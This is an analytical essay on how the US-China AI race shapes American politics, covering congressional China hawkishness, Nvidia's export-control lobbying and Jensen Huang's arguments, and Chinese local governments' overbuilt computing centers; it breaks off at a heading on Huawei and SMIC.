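Criticizing China carries little risk for an American politician. In March 2026, 71% of American adults had an unfavorable view of the country (Silver and Clancy, 2026, *Americans’ views of China have grown somewhat more positive in recent years*). Few organized groups defend China. Companies that profit from trade with it have a reason to, but Leung, a political scientist who studied corporate lobbying, found that they failed to get legislators to speak up for trade. Companies with grievances about their treatment in China did get legislators to speak against it.

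However, politicians now have less to gain from hostility toward China. The share of Americans with an unfavorable view of the country has fallen from 83% in 2023. Since 2024, the share who call China an enemy has fallen from 59% to 44% among Republicans and from 28% to 14% among Democrats. It is still 55% among Republicans aged 50 and over, so calling China an enemy appeals to far more voters in a Republican primary than in a Democratic one.

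Candidates of both parties attack each other over China. The Washington Post's *As China's power grows, US election candidates are using it* reported 171 ads mentioning China during the 2024 campaign. The fact-checker Kertscher (2022) found ads that misleadingly accused politicians of supporting policies that benefit China when the policies were meant to benefit the United States.

It is unclear how many votes the ads win. The Diplomat (2022) reported little evidence that political ads can change the outcome of an election. Tim Ryan, an Ohio Democrat who campaigned on "us versus China", won 70% of the vote in his 2022 Senate primary but lost to JD Vance in November.

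Politicians respond to campaign ads about China even if voters don't. *Getting Tough on China* (Wichowsky and Weiss 2021) compared ads from the 2010 midterms with the bills the winners later cosponsored. Incumbents whose opponents had called them soft on China took tougher positions after reelection. Challengers who had attacked their opponents over China were more likely to cosponsor bills about it, although the ads were a noisy predictor overall.

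For *Do external threats increase bipartisanship in the United States?*, Yeung and Xu surveyed 3,335 Democrats and Republicans in September 2023. Some read a warning about China's military, spying and subsidies, attributed at random to the Biden administration, the Trump administration or nonpartisan experts. The rest read nothing. The warning raised support in both parties for military spending, for less trade and scientific exchange with China, and for financial help to American companies in strategic industries. It did so whichever source was named. Yet people who read it did not rate China as a significantly greater threat than the others did. The warning may have given them a reason to support these policies without making them more afraid. Yeung and Xu didn't ask whether people would vote for a politician who delivered the warning.

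The political benefit is less clear for AI. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 43% of adults said it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI. The share was 54% among Republicans and 34% among Democrats. But most voters don't want to give up safety for that lead. Gallup found this in 2025 with a question that didn't mention China, and later polls that did mention it had similar results. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, about 8 in 10 voters chose careful development over rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, *Voters say go slow on AI development*, 2025). Swartz, in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports that a majority supported stricter regulation even when told that the United States might lose its lead as a result.

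Trump's own voters are divided over whether AI safety or beating China matters more. Those who identify as MAGA split 42% to 42%, while 54% of his other voters preferred safety, according to *Job losses, China threats split GOP on Trump's AI agenda* (2026). America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, found that mentioning China weakens support for limits on AI, but that only a minority supports rapid development even then. A candidate who gains from being tough on China can therefore still lose votes by citing China as a reason to drop AI rules. That may be another reason the ad for Chris Gober promised to "defeat China" without mentioning AI.

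### What the China label does for a bill

Responsible Statecraft argues that lawmakers and lobbyists cite even weak links to China to win support for their causes, and gives teenage vaping as one example. Such links do little for most bills. CSIS's *All Bark and No Bite?* counted 576 bills with China-related content between January 2023 and August 2024. Five of them, less than 1%, became law, while Congress usually enacts 1% to 2% of bills. The count leaves out the end of the session, when Congress passes much of its legislation, but it provides no evidence that a link to China improves a standalone bill's chances.

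A bill can help its sponsor even if it fails. In September 2024, about eight weeks before the election, House leaders held a "China Week" with votes on 25 bills, many of which had been sitting in committee. They brought the bills up under a procedure for noncontroversial measures, according to Morgan Lewis' *US House of Representatives Holds ‘China Week’* (2024). Members could then tell voters at home that they had voted against Beijing, whether or not the Senate passed the bills.

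The more reliable route is the annual defense authorization act, which Congress has passed every year for more than six decades. *The Role of Congress in U.S.-China Relations* (Chivvis and Miller, 2023) found that the act's mentions of China rose from 32 for fiscal 2018 to 268 for fiscal 2023. CSIS cites a count of about 200 China-related provisions in the fiscal 2024 act. The BIOSECURE Act, which restricts federal dealings with certain Chinese biotechnology companies, stalled in the Senate because Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, opposed it. A weaker version became law in December 2025 as part of the defense act.

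The Endless Frontier Act shows how the label can change a bill's chances. Eric Schmidt advised Chuck Schumer on the bill, which Schumer and a Republican senator, Todd Young, introduced in May 2020. It would have given the National Science Foundation $100 billion over five years for research in fields such as AI, but it died without a vote.

They tried again in 2021, when Schumer combined the bill with $52 billion for chip factories and with the Strategic Competition Act, a package of foreign-policy measures against China. Rand Paul had cast the only vote against that package in committee, according to World Politics Review's *Don’t Forget Beijing’s Role in America’s Hawkish Turn on China*. The combined bill, renamed the United States Innovation and Competition Act, passed the Senate by 68 to 32 in June, with 19 Republicans in favor. E-International Relations attributes their support to a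 shared opposition to China's authoritarianism. The Hill's *Progressive poll finds broad support for China competitiveness bill* later reported that 63% of Republican voters backed the bill.

The label probably helped, but other things had changed too. Schumer had become majority leader and could bring his own bill to the floor, and a chip shortage was closing car factories. The senators also cut the bill's cost by counting the foundation's existing budget toward the $100 billion, which removed about half of the new money, according to E-International Relations. The House then passed its own version with a single Republican vote. In the final law, the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, Congress funded subsidies for chip factories up front but left most of the research money to future budgets, which have fallen well short.

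### The Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party

In January 2023 the House voted 365 to 65 to create a select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. The committee can hold hearings and investigate, but it can't take up legislation, so it depends on publicity. It held its first hearing in prime time. The House has to renew the committee every two years, which gives committee members a reason to keep the subject in the news. *The Big Picture*, a review of 2025 by the consultancy The Asia Group, counted 31 letters from the committee urging companies to take particular actions and 12 public letters of investigation. Technology companies received more of these letters than companies in any other industry.

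A seat on the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party can help a member's career. Two of its members, Ashley Hinson and Raja Krishnamoorthi, ran for the Senate in the 2026 elections. Its first chairman, Mike Gallagher, left Congress in April 2024 and became head of Palantir's defense business that August. Gallagher had been a China hawk for years before that, so the job is poor evidence that he held his views to advance his career. But other members can see that a record like his can lead to a job in the defense industry.

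On April 16, 2026, the committee held a hearing called "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge". The same day, it published its own investigation of Chinese chip smuggling and model copying, which could not have drawn on the witnesses' testimony. The chairman, John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican, said the United States had to "maintain a decisive lead in the AI race" (Rosen, 2026, *AI Competition with China Continues to Heat Up*). He cited a $2.5 billion chip-smuggling case the Justice Department had announced the month before.

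Some of the other evidence came from companies that would gain if Washington restricted the Chinese developers they accuse. Mahmood (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, cited OpenAI's February letter to the committee and Anthropic's post on distillation in his written testimony. The smuggling case is stronger evidence because prosecutors have to prove it in court.

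Mahmood also testified that China's best models were generally considered about seven months behind America's. But in Pew's survey two months later, 36% of adults said China was more advanced in AI, and 12% said the United States was. Pew didn't ask respondents where they got their impressions.

Several Democrats on the committee connected the threat to their districts (House Select Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Khanna and Select Committee Democrats Question Witnesses During Hearing*, 2026). Greg Stanton, who represents the Phoenix area, where Intel and TSMC have plants, pointed to America's shortage of facilities for packaging advanced chips. Shontel Brown of Cleveland talked about union jobs. Jill Tokuda of Hawaii said that China had "no guardrails", although the country has regulated generative AI since 2023.

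Within about a week of the hearing, the House Foreign Affairs Committee, which writes export-control law, approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. Moolenaar was an original cosponsor, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Supports Trump Administration's Actions to Stop China's AI Theft*. The hearing probably came too late to inspire the bill, but it gave supporters publicity just before the vote.

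### Money for districts

Stanton's concern with packaging plants is easy to understand because a new one would bring jobs to his voters. Members' motives for supporting military spending are harder to interpret. For fiscal 2023, the Pentagon requested $6.1 billion for the Pacific Deterrence Initiative, which pays for forces and bases in Asia and the Pacific, and Congress authorized $11.5 billion. Chivvis and Miller treat this as a sign that Congress is sometimes more aggressive than the military. Few members represent Pacific bases, so most who voted for the increase were not bringing construction work to their districts, although some have missile factories there.

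Data centers once seemed to offer members a similar benefit. They bring construction work and tax revenue, but claiming credit for one has been risky since data centers lost at the ballot box in November 2026. Members now use the China argument to defend an unpopular project rather than to win a popular one.

### One threat, opposite remedies

Both parties saw China as a threat, but "there's no agreement on what to do about it," the conservative China critic Gordon Chang told The Washington Times (2021). The same is true of AI. Republicans disagree about chip sales to China. Senators Tom Cotton, Pete Ricketts and Mike Rounds tried to stop the Trump administration from allowing sales of advanced chips, and criticized it when it did. David Sacks argued that Chinese AI should run on American chips, so that China would have less reason to build its own.

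In 2025 the two sides fought over the GAIN AI Act, which would have required chipmakers to fill American orders before selling to China. The Senate added it to the defense bill, but negotiators removed it after Sacks, Nvidia and House leaders opposed it. Presenting the measure as a way to beat China was not enough to pass it, even in a must-pass bill, when its opponents could also claim to be beating China.

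AI rules divide Congress in the same way. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, wants to win by innovating faster and "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations", as Fox News quotes him. Ro Khanna, now the Select Committee's senior Democrat, argued at the April hearing that national security requires "smart regulations". He got some support from Mahmood, who wanted $50 million to $100 million a year for the government's AI standards center.

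Democrats are split over data centers. When Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a moratorium, Senator Mark Warner of Virginia called it "idiocy" and warned that it would give China an edge. A voter who hears that a member wants to beat China in AI learns very little about how that member will vote.

### The attacks on Bernie Sanders

On April 29, 2026, Sanders held a panel at the Capitol on the danger AI poses to humanity. American researchers attended, and two Chinese academics joined online, Broadband Breakfast reported. The two were Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who chairs an expert committee on AI governance that China's science ministry supports, and Zeng Yi, dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance.

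The criticism began before the panel met. Representative Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, wrote that Sanders wanted to give the Chinese Communist Party "a seat at the table" in deciding how America handles AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Marc Andreessen also objected. A Townhall column, *Herr Platner Is Taking Democrat Credibility Down With Him* (2026), connected the panel to the moratorium and raised the question of "whose side he’s really on". House Intelligence Committee chairman Rick Crawford called Sanders a threat to national security, according to Particle News' *House Intel Chair Calls Sanders a National Security Threat*.

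The critics had a point about the guests, whose official roles may have limited what they could say about Beijing. But Sanders streamed the discussion live, and none of these critics identified a secret it could have revealed. Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026) reports his reply that if Trump could sit down with Xi, scientists from the two countries could sit down too. About two weeks later, Bessent said the United States and China would set up a protocol on AI safety. He said this was possible only because America was ahead, according to Axios' *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China*.

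Sanders himself lost little. He doesn't face voters again until 2030, and in 2021 he was the only member of the Democratic caucus to vote against the Innovation and Competition Act. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* reported that by September he was arranging a private briefing on AI risks for senators of both parties.

The attacks matter more to members with less secure seats. Chivvis and Miller, who interviewed congressional staff, describe moderates who worry that voters will see restraint as weak or un-American. The Aspen Institute (2022) noted that some senators had threatened to withhold support from nominees who weren't tough enough on China. Contact with Beijing doesn't always hurt a member politically. Steve Daines, a Montana Republican, met China's premier in 2025 and became a kind of Senate envoy, but he was supporting Trump's trade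 diplomacy and not asking anyone to slow AI down.

### Conviction or votes

Members may simply have become hawkish because of what China did. Carothers and Sun argue this in *Why Polarization Won't Stop Washington's New Bipartisan Consensus on China*, using 638 bills and 3,860 tweets by senators between 2013 and 2023. They trace the change to 2017 and 2018, when Americans learned about mass detentions in Xinjiang and large-scale theft of intellectual property, and when Chinese companies began to lead in 5G networks. Senators' tweets referred to these events. Carothers and Sun also think Trump's influence was limited, since Democrats who opposed him on nearly everything else joined the consensus.

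The events were real, but tweets about them are weak evidence of motive, because a senator who cared only about votes would cite the same events. Timing doesn't settle the question of motive either, because the share of Americans with an unfavorable view of China rose from 48% to 60% between spring 2018 and spring 2019, just as Congress was becoming more active.

Comparing districts is more revealing, because China's conduct is the same for every member. *From Tiananmen to outsourcing* found that competition from Chinese imports pushed legislators in hard-hit districts toward positions hostile to China. Republicans from such districts also criticized China more in press releases while still supporting freer trade, according to the University of Kansas's *Use of ‘China bashing’ rhetoric reveals partisan divide, study finds* (2022). They seem to have offered voters criticism of China instead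 of protection from its exports. These studies are good evidence of electoral pressure on trade, but there is no comparable map of districts that China has harmed through AI.

Other evidence suggests that members act more from conviction than for votes. At the start of the 2026 campaign, no member of the Select Committee was defending a toss-up seat, and only two House members in toss-up districts had led a China bill in 2025. If votes were the main motive, members in close races should be the most active. Congress also did more on China as public opinion of the country softened. It held 56 hearings on China in 2025, 47% more than the year before. China came up in about 4.5% of the measures introduced in the first seven months of 2025 (Zhang, 2025, *The 119th Congress’s Emerging Legislative Blueprint on China*) and in 6.8% of those introduced from August to December (Zhang, 2026, *A Congress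 Approaching Midterms that Reacts to Turbulent U.S.-China Relations*).

Party primaries could explain part of this, because a member in a safe Republican seat is more likely to lose to a primary challenger than to a Democrat. Republicans sponsored 337 of the 365 measures in the later period, and Republican voters' views of China hardly changed between 2025 and 2026.

Classified briefings are the hardest influence to assess, since outsiders can't find out what was said. In March 2024 the House Energy and Commerce Committee heard one before voting on a bill by the Select Committee's leaders that would make ByteDance sell TikTok or face a ban. TikTok had urged its users to complain, and calls flooded congressional offices, but the committee approved the bill 50 to 0. Members may have ignored the callers because the briefing alarmed them, or because many of the callers were too young to vote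 and polls that spring generally found more support for a ban than opposition.

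## Who gains from playing down the competition

Companies that sell to China gain when Washington worries less about it, and Nvidia has more at stake than most. Jensen Huang, who ran the chipmaker until November 2026, spent years asking for permission to sell AI chips in China. He sometimes argued that the sales were harmless and sometimes warned that China might win the AI race.

### Nvidia's China sales under each export control

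The US government restricted exports of Nvidia's best AI chips to China in 2022, and Nvidia designed weaker ones that complied. When the government restricted those too, in October 2023, Nvidia designed another, the H20. The yearly figures in the table come from Nvidia's annual reports and cover everything it sold to China and Hong Kong, including graphics cards for games. The quarterly figures cover only AI chips.

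| Period | What governments did | Nvidia's sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| Year to January 2022 | No special limits on AI chips | $7.1 billion, 26% of revenue |
| Year to January 2023 | Washington restricted the best chips | $5.8 billion, 21% |
| Year to January 2024 | Washington restricted the first substitutes | $10.3 billion, 17% |
| Year to January 2025 | Washington allowed the H20 | $17.1 billion, 13% |
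| Quarter to April 2025 | Washington restricted the H20 in April | $4.6 billion of H20s |
| Quarter to October 2025 | Washington allowed the H20 again, but Beijing discouraged purchases | About $50 million of H20s |
| Quarter to October 2026 | Washington licensed the stronger H200, with a 25% tariff | $2.4 billion of licensed chips |

Nvidia's Chinese sales nearly tripled between the 2023 and 2025 fiscal years despite the early export controls, though its sales elsewhere grew faster. The April 2025 restriction hurt more, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for H20 chips and supplies it could no longer use.

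AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) gives the latest figure, $2.4 billion, about 2% of Nvidia's revenue that quarter. Colette Kress, the interim CEO, said in November that Nvidia had stopped these shipments but did not explain why. Beijing had already restricted imports, and about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong.

### Huang's two arguments

| Date | What Huang said | How it supports selling |
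|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | If China can't buy American chips, it will build its own | Controls create a competitor |
| April 2025 | China is "right behind us" in AI | Controls have not held China back |
| May 2025 | There is "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" | Legal sales don't end up with banned buyers |
| July 2025 | China's military won't rely on American chips | Sales don't make China more dangerous |
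| November 2025 | "China is going to win the AI race" | America needs lighter rules and more customers |
| April 2026 | Conceding the Chinese market is "a disservice to our country" | Selling is patriotic |

Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) quotes Huang's April 2026 podcast remark. His prediction of a Chinese victory came three days after Trump said in a television interview that he would keep Nvidia's most advanced chips for Americans. Within hours Huang softened the prediction, saying China was "nanoseconds behind" and America could win by attracting developers worldwide.

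Both arguments support lifting the export controls. If China is about to win anyway, the controls have failed and American companies are giving up sales for nothing. If the chips are harmless, lifting the controls poses little risk to the country. Someone could sincerely believe both arguments, but they are hard to combine, because the closer the race is, the more a large shipment of chips might affect who wins.

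Huang's reassurances were weaker than his warnings. Reuters had reported in January 2024, from public tender documents, that Chinese military bodies were still buying small numbers of Nvidia chips. When Huang denied diversion in May 2025, the Commerce Department had been investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, since 2024. The department asked Nvidia for records that same month, possibly after his remark, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026).

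Huang had a large personal stake in the outcome. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in big blow to AI boom* (2026) reports that he owned about 3.61% of a company worth roughly $4 trillion. A 1% rise in the share price therefore made him about $1.4 billion richer. He resigned on November 12, 2026, after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed. The scandal damaged his standing in Washington, but it is not evidence about whether chip sales help or harm the United States.

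### Lobbying and access

CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* (2026) reports that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, helped direct a lobbying effort of nearly $10.5 million to protect the industry's sales to China. He did so at the Semiconductor Industry Association, where he is a longtime board member. *NVIDIA's China Chip Lobbying, Checked Against the Public Filings* (Pritchard, 2026) found no explanation in the public filings for $3.7 million of the CBS total. But even $10.5 million is small for Nvidia, which sold that much to China in less than ten hours at its average rate in the quarter to October 2026.

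Personal access probably mattered more than the money. Trump's decision to allow H200 sales followed months of lobbying by Huang, and CBS's sources said Teter spoke several times a day with officials, including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. *Jensen out* (Fried, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that Trump authorized a crackdown on suspected chip diverters three times in 2026 and that Lutnick repeatedly stood in the way. But Trump also had his own reasons to go easy on China. He wanted to preserve a trade truce, and he suggested that Lutnick may have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing.

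Nvidia formed a political action committee in August 2026 (Lee, 2026, *Nvidia forms PAC to expand Washington lobbying*), but the company may now push less hard on China. *Nvidia rules out Huang’s return, forms export compliance panel* (Tao and Chi, 2026) describes a new board committee on national security and export controls. Nvidia's new chair, Harvey Jones, acknowledged that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace" (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval*).

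### Would selling chips help or hurt the United States?

Supporters of selling Nvidia's chips to China have a serious argument. Most AI developers write software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and adapting that software to another company's chips takes time and money. If Chinese developers keep using Nvidia's chips, Huawei gets fewer customers and less help in improving its own software. The US government also keeps the power to cut off supplies later, and Chinese customers help pay for Nvidia's research.

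Opponents reply that what Chinese developers lack most is compute. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Axios reported in May 2026 that a Commerce Department analysis had found DeepSeek's V4 Pro model to be about eight months behind the American frontier. Opponents expect that gap to shrink if Chinese developers get more chips.

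Much depends on whether Chinese chipmakers are short of customers or of production capacity. If they can make the equivalent of 400,000 H200s a year and Nvidia delivers the 600,000 now in Hong Kong, Chinese developers would immediately get the equivalent of a year and a half of domestic production. The United States might gain in the long run if Huawei lost customers and cut its output, but if Huawei could still sell every chip it made, the imports would add to China's compute. The second outcome looks more likely, because Chinese demand was growing in late 2026 and Huawei made far fewer chips than Nvidia.

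The claim that Chinese sales pay for American research is also weaker when chips are scarce. Kress cited a backlog of orders for newer chips as a reason tighter rules would not hurt Nvidia's overall revenue. If other customers will buy whatever Nvidia can make, losing Chinese sales barely reduces its research budget. The claim would be stronger if the AI boom ended and Nvidia had chips it couldn't sell.

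Beijing's behavior partly supports both sides. Jacob Feldgoise, a Georgetown researcher, told Technopolis News that Beijing prefers to build demand for China's own chips. That suggests Beijing also thinks imports could weaken Huawei. But Washington can't count on keeping China dependent, because Beijing can limit purchases to what its developers urgently need. Several large Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s when Nvidia stopped shipping.

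Chinese developers can also use chips that never enter China. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's banned Grace Blackwell chips, possibly in data centers abroad. The controls have therefore restricted access less than their supporters wanted, so it is hard to judge what a strict ban would achieve.

The US government tried to close this gap in November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a license for advanced chips if they know a data center will use them to provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. That is about 760 H200s by Nvidia's published specifications. The rule also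 requires licenses for many chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that issued the rule, states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it.

The investment bank Jefferies expects the new rules to reduce Nvidia's data-center revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, not counting any sales to replacement customers. At the rate of its last quarter of shipments, Nvidia would have earned only $9.6 billion a year from licensed sales to China. By late 2026, it apparently had more to lose from limits on data centers in other countries than from the H200 rules that Huang had worked to change.

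### David Sacks and his investments

David Sacks, who argued inside the White House for selling chips to China, accepts that there is a race. *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* (Moriarty, 2026) reports that in June 2026, after leaving his post as AI czar, he put the American lead at six to nine months and warned that the US could lose it through overregulation. He plays down other dangers. In September, CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026) quoted him as saying that fear of AI was "becoming a panic".

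Transformer lists Palantir, Meta, Amazon and xAI among Sacks's investments. A White House ethics waiver in 2025 stated that he had sold or was selling most of his AI holdings. That November, The New York Times reported that he still had stakes in at least 449 companies with ties to AI. Sacks called the paper's account of his conflicts baseless. *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), from the Revolving Door Project, which campaigns against corporate influence, accuses him of steering policy to benefit the industry.

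The charge fits his opposition to AI rules better than his support for chip sales to China. Lighter rules would help almost any AI investor. But Meta, Amazon and xAI buy huge numbers of chips, so they could benefit if China got fewer, and Palantir sells software to a military that prepares to fight China. His belief that America wins by spreading its technology may explain his position on chips better than these investments do.

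### Other companies and universities

Makers of chipmaking machines depend on China even more than Nvidia does. Applied Materials and Lam Research earned about 37% and 42% of their revenue there in fiscal 2024. Some of that revenue came from Chinese chipmakers stockpiling machines before Washington could tighten its rules, so the prospect of controls raised sales for a while. ABC News describes a Senate proposal for tougher rules that the American companies might welcome. It would make the Netherlands and Japan match American limits, so foreign competitors couldn't take the sales that the Americans have to give up.

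Some companies benefit both from warnings about China and from trade with it. Meta funds the American Edge Project's warnings about China, but it also belongs to the Information Technology Industry Council, which has opposed stronger chip controls. Elon Musk's Tesla has a large factory in Shanghai that Beijing could retaliate against, while his AI company would benefit if Chinese competitors had fewer chips. Trump consulted Musk before authorizing the latest crackdown, according to Fried and colleagues. Trump couldn't have predicted Musk's advice from Musk's business interests alone.

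American companies that use free Chinese models have a more straightforward reason to play down the competition. Airbnb's CEO, Brian Chesky, said in 2025 that the company relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen because it was good, fast and cheap. Martin Casado, a partner at a16z, estimated that year that 20% to 30% of the start-ups pitching to his firm used open models and that about 80% of those used Chinese ones, which would be roughly a fifth of all the start-ups. The firm's founders warn about Chinese dominance, but it may own shares in companies that save money by using Chinese AI.

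Universities want Chinese students and research partners. American universities had about 266,000 Chinese students in 2024–25, many of whom paid full tuition. In 2017, two colleges at the University of Illinois bought insurance that would pay up to $60 million if an event such as a visa restriction sharply cut their income from Chinese students. But universities also receive research money that Congress provides to compete with China. They can ask for both the students and the money by arguing that America needs foreign talent to win, so they don't have to deny that there is a race.

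### Beijing's message to other countries

The Chinese government tells other countries that it favors cooperation on AI and that the United States wants to dominate. In October 2023, Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, which opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI development. In July 2025, three days after the White House published "Winning the Race", Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization at a conference in Shanghai.

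The American plan made his task easier. Samm Sacks, who was in Shanghai for the conference, told Transformer that a Chinese participant had complained about the plan's opening line on "global dominance", saying it made it very hard to argue for safety guardrails in China.

Beijing could gain allies against export controls, votes at the United Nations and customers for Chinese technology. Its offer of cooperation has some substance, since a country that can't afford American AI can download a Chinese model and run it on its own computers. But the offer is weak evidence that China isn't competing, because countries often cooperate with their customers while competing with their rivals, and China's 2017 plan openly aimed for world leadership in AI.

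Chinese state media also make an argument much like Huang's. Zhang (2026), in *Nvidia CEO’s exit highlights mounting politicization of US tech*, quotes Chinese experts who say that tighter limits won't stop China and could encourage more innovation at home. The controls could help China's chipmakers later, but Beijing may still object to them because they could hurt its AI developers now. Beijing's refusal of most H200s is better evidence of what it believes than state media coverage is, because it gave up compute that Chinese companies wanted.

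### Advocates who gain if people doubt the race

Some groups that sell nothing in China would still find their work easier if fewer people believed in an AI race. Advocates of AI regulation and antitrust enforcement would no longer have to explain why their rules wouldn't help Beijing. Opponents of military spending and data centers would face one less argument for them.

Companies can also gain from playing down the competition. In 2025, Christopher Lehane of OpenAI cited China to argue against state laws. In May 2026, he proposed a global system of AI governance that could include China. If that system replaced differing national rules, OpenAI might spend less on compliance.

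These advocates often have less money than the companies they criticize. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, according to POGO. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". He was exaggerating, since Anthropic had funded the Public First network.

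Not all of them play China down, either. Public Citizen wants to cut the Pentagon's budget, but its *How Howard Lutnick's Commerce Department Mishandled the Nvidia Chip-Smuggling Scandal* attacks officials for their handling of chips that may have reached China. Many people who fear catastrophic AI also support chip controls.

People who advocate a policy for its own sake can be too quick to accept convenient evidence if they are strongly committed to the cause. They may seem more trustworthy than a chipmaker that wants revenue, because they usually have less money to gain by saying things they don't believe. But they can't remove their conflict of interest by selling it, as a shareholder can by selling shares.

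It may be more useful to ask what speakers would lose if they were wrong. Someone who wants America and China to slow AI down together has a strong reason to find out whether China would comply, because cheating by China could cause the disaster she wants to prevent. Someone who opposes a data center because of its noise would benefit from blocking it whether or not China is racing. Nvidia would keep the money from its chip sales even if those sales helped China's military.

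## Who benefits inside China

American companies cite the AI race when they ask Washington for help. In China, the government usually makes the argument first, and local officials, companies and scientists then compete for money by showing that their work serves its goals. Chinese leaders talk more about self-reliance and catching up than about winning a race, so the people who gain most are usually those who can offer a Chinese substitute for American technology.

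### How a slogan becomes local money

In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, that China needed AI hardware and software under its own control. He also called for support through taxes, public spending and government procurement, according to a translation by CSET. Officials in Zhejiang, Jilin and Shandong soon held special meetings to endorse his instructions. Lingua Sinica's *Directing AI* describes this as *biaotai*, a public declaration of alignment with the leadership. By July 2026 the five-year plans of China's 31 provinces mentioned AI more than 1,400 times, according to People's Daily's *China's 31 Provinces to Advance Differentiated AI Development* (2026), and 23 provinces planned to strengthen or optimize their computing infrastructure.

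Political scientist Jinghan Zeng studied an earlier round of local AI planning in *China's Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2020), using published Chinese documents, interviews and fieldwork in China. Zeng argues that Beijing kept its 2017 AI plan vague so that local governments could fit their own interests into it. Fourteen provinces had already published 20 AI plans in 2015 and 2016, and some relabeled old plans to get central support. Eleven provinces then set 2020 targets for their AI industries that totaled 344 billion yuan, more than twice the national target of 150 billion. One widely cited estimate put the actual industry at 57 billion yuan in 2019.

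Companies relabeled their work too. Zeng cites a Deloitte report that "90% or even 99%" of China's AI companies were fake and used the label to get subsidies. The range is too wide to treat as a measurement, since 90% would leave ten times as many real companies as 99%. But the incentive is clear. Cheng (2025) finds that local governments rely more on financial support than on orders to align AI companies with Beijing's objectives. A company that wants the support has to describe its work in Beijing's terms.

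*Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China* (Zeng, 2021), a later study of official statements, argues that the central government presents AI as a security matter to mobilize local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public. Official statements show how Beijing makes this argument, but not whether the audience believes it. Zeng's earlier work suggests that many local officials cared mainly about growth, and he concluded that geopolitics was largely irrelevant to what they did. That conclusion is harder to maintain today because, since 2022, the chip controls have given even purely commercial Chinese companies a reason to keep track of American policy, and Beijing has tightened its control over local government.

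### Half-empty data centers

Huxiu's *全国500座智算中心* (2026), a Chinese commentary, describes how local officials turned Beijing's goal of national control over computing power, which is hard to measure, into easily counted figures they could report upward, such as money invested and racks installed. Companies care about how many hours the chips run and what each answer costs. The commentary concludes that centers stand idle because officials followed their instructions too well.

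A local official can benefit from opening a computing center even if it loses money. Dong'e, a county in Shandong, planned one costing 1.5 billion yuan. Suppose the equipment in such a center lasts five years, losing 300 million yuan of value a year, and electricity, staff and interest cost another 100 million a year. If the center could earn 700 million a year at full use, it would break even at 57% utilization and lose 190 million a year at 30%. But the official who opened it could report 1.5 billion yuan of investment immediately, and might have a better job elsewhere before the losses mounted.

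A Reuters report in the Malay Mail (2025) put actual utilization at 20% to 30%. Huxiu cites an estimate of about 30% from a research institute of the server maker Inspur, which has no obvious reason to exaggerate a glut. A government think tank counted 3.8 billion hours of available chip time in 2025, of which customers used 1.4 billion. The unused time is equivalent to about 274,000 chips sitting idle all year.

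In July 2025 Xi complained that local governments always proposed the same few things, including AI and computing power. "Should every province in the country be developing industries in these areas?" he asked, according to Bloomberg Law's *Xi Questions Local Officials on EV, AI Plans in Rare Rebuke* (2025). The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn't enough* reports that he warned against officials who invest hastily and are gone by the time the debts emerge. The state planning agency had already tightened its scrutiny of new projects and banned local governments from small ones.

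Building continued after Xi's warning. A year later, Guangdong authorities announced a 100 billion yuan data park on a barren island in the small town of Shatian (Chen (2026), in *Backlash vs boom*). That same month, a planning agency official was still warning provinces against "blind expansion".

Rivalry with America explains only part of this. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) points out that China's largest data-center clusters are in regions such as Inner Mongolia and Ningxia, where wind and solar farms produce more power than the grid can absorb. Chinese cities also crowd into industries that have little to do with the AI race. Huxiu cites a count in which 119 cities named AI in their latest five-year plans, while 257 named the "low-altitude economy" of drones and small aircraft.

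Less money has also been wasted than one might guess from the number of empty buildings. Reuters found 24.7 billion yuan of state investment in computing centers in procurement documents from 2024, about a fifth of what Alibaba alone planned to spend on AI per year, on average. Some local investments have succeeded. Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia with cheap power, has attracted several of the country's largest technology companies. Sixth Tone compares the idle centers to the unused fiber-optic cable of the dot-com bust, which later carried much of the internet's traffic. The buildings and power lines may also become useful later, but the chips will be obsolete much sooner than the cable was.

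### Huawei and SMIC

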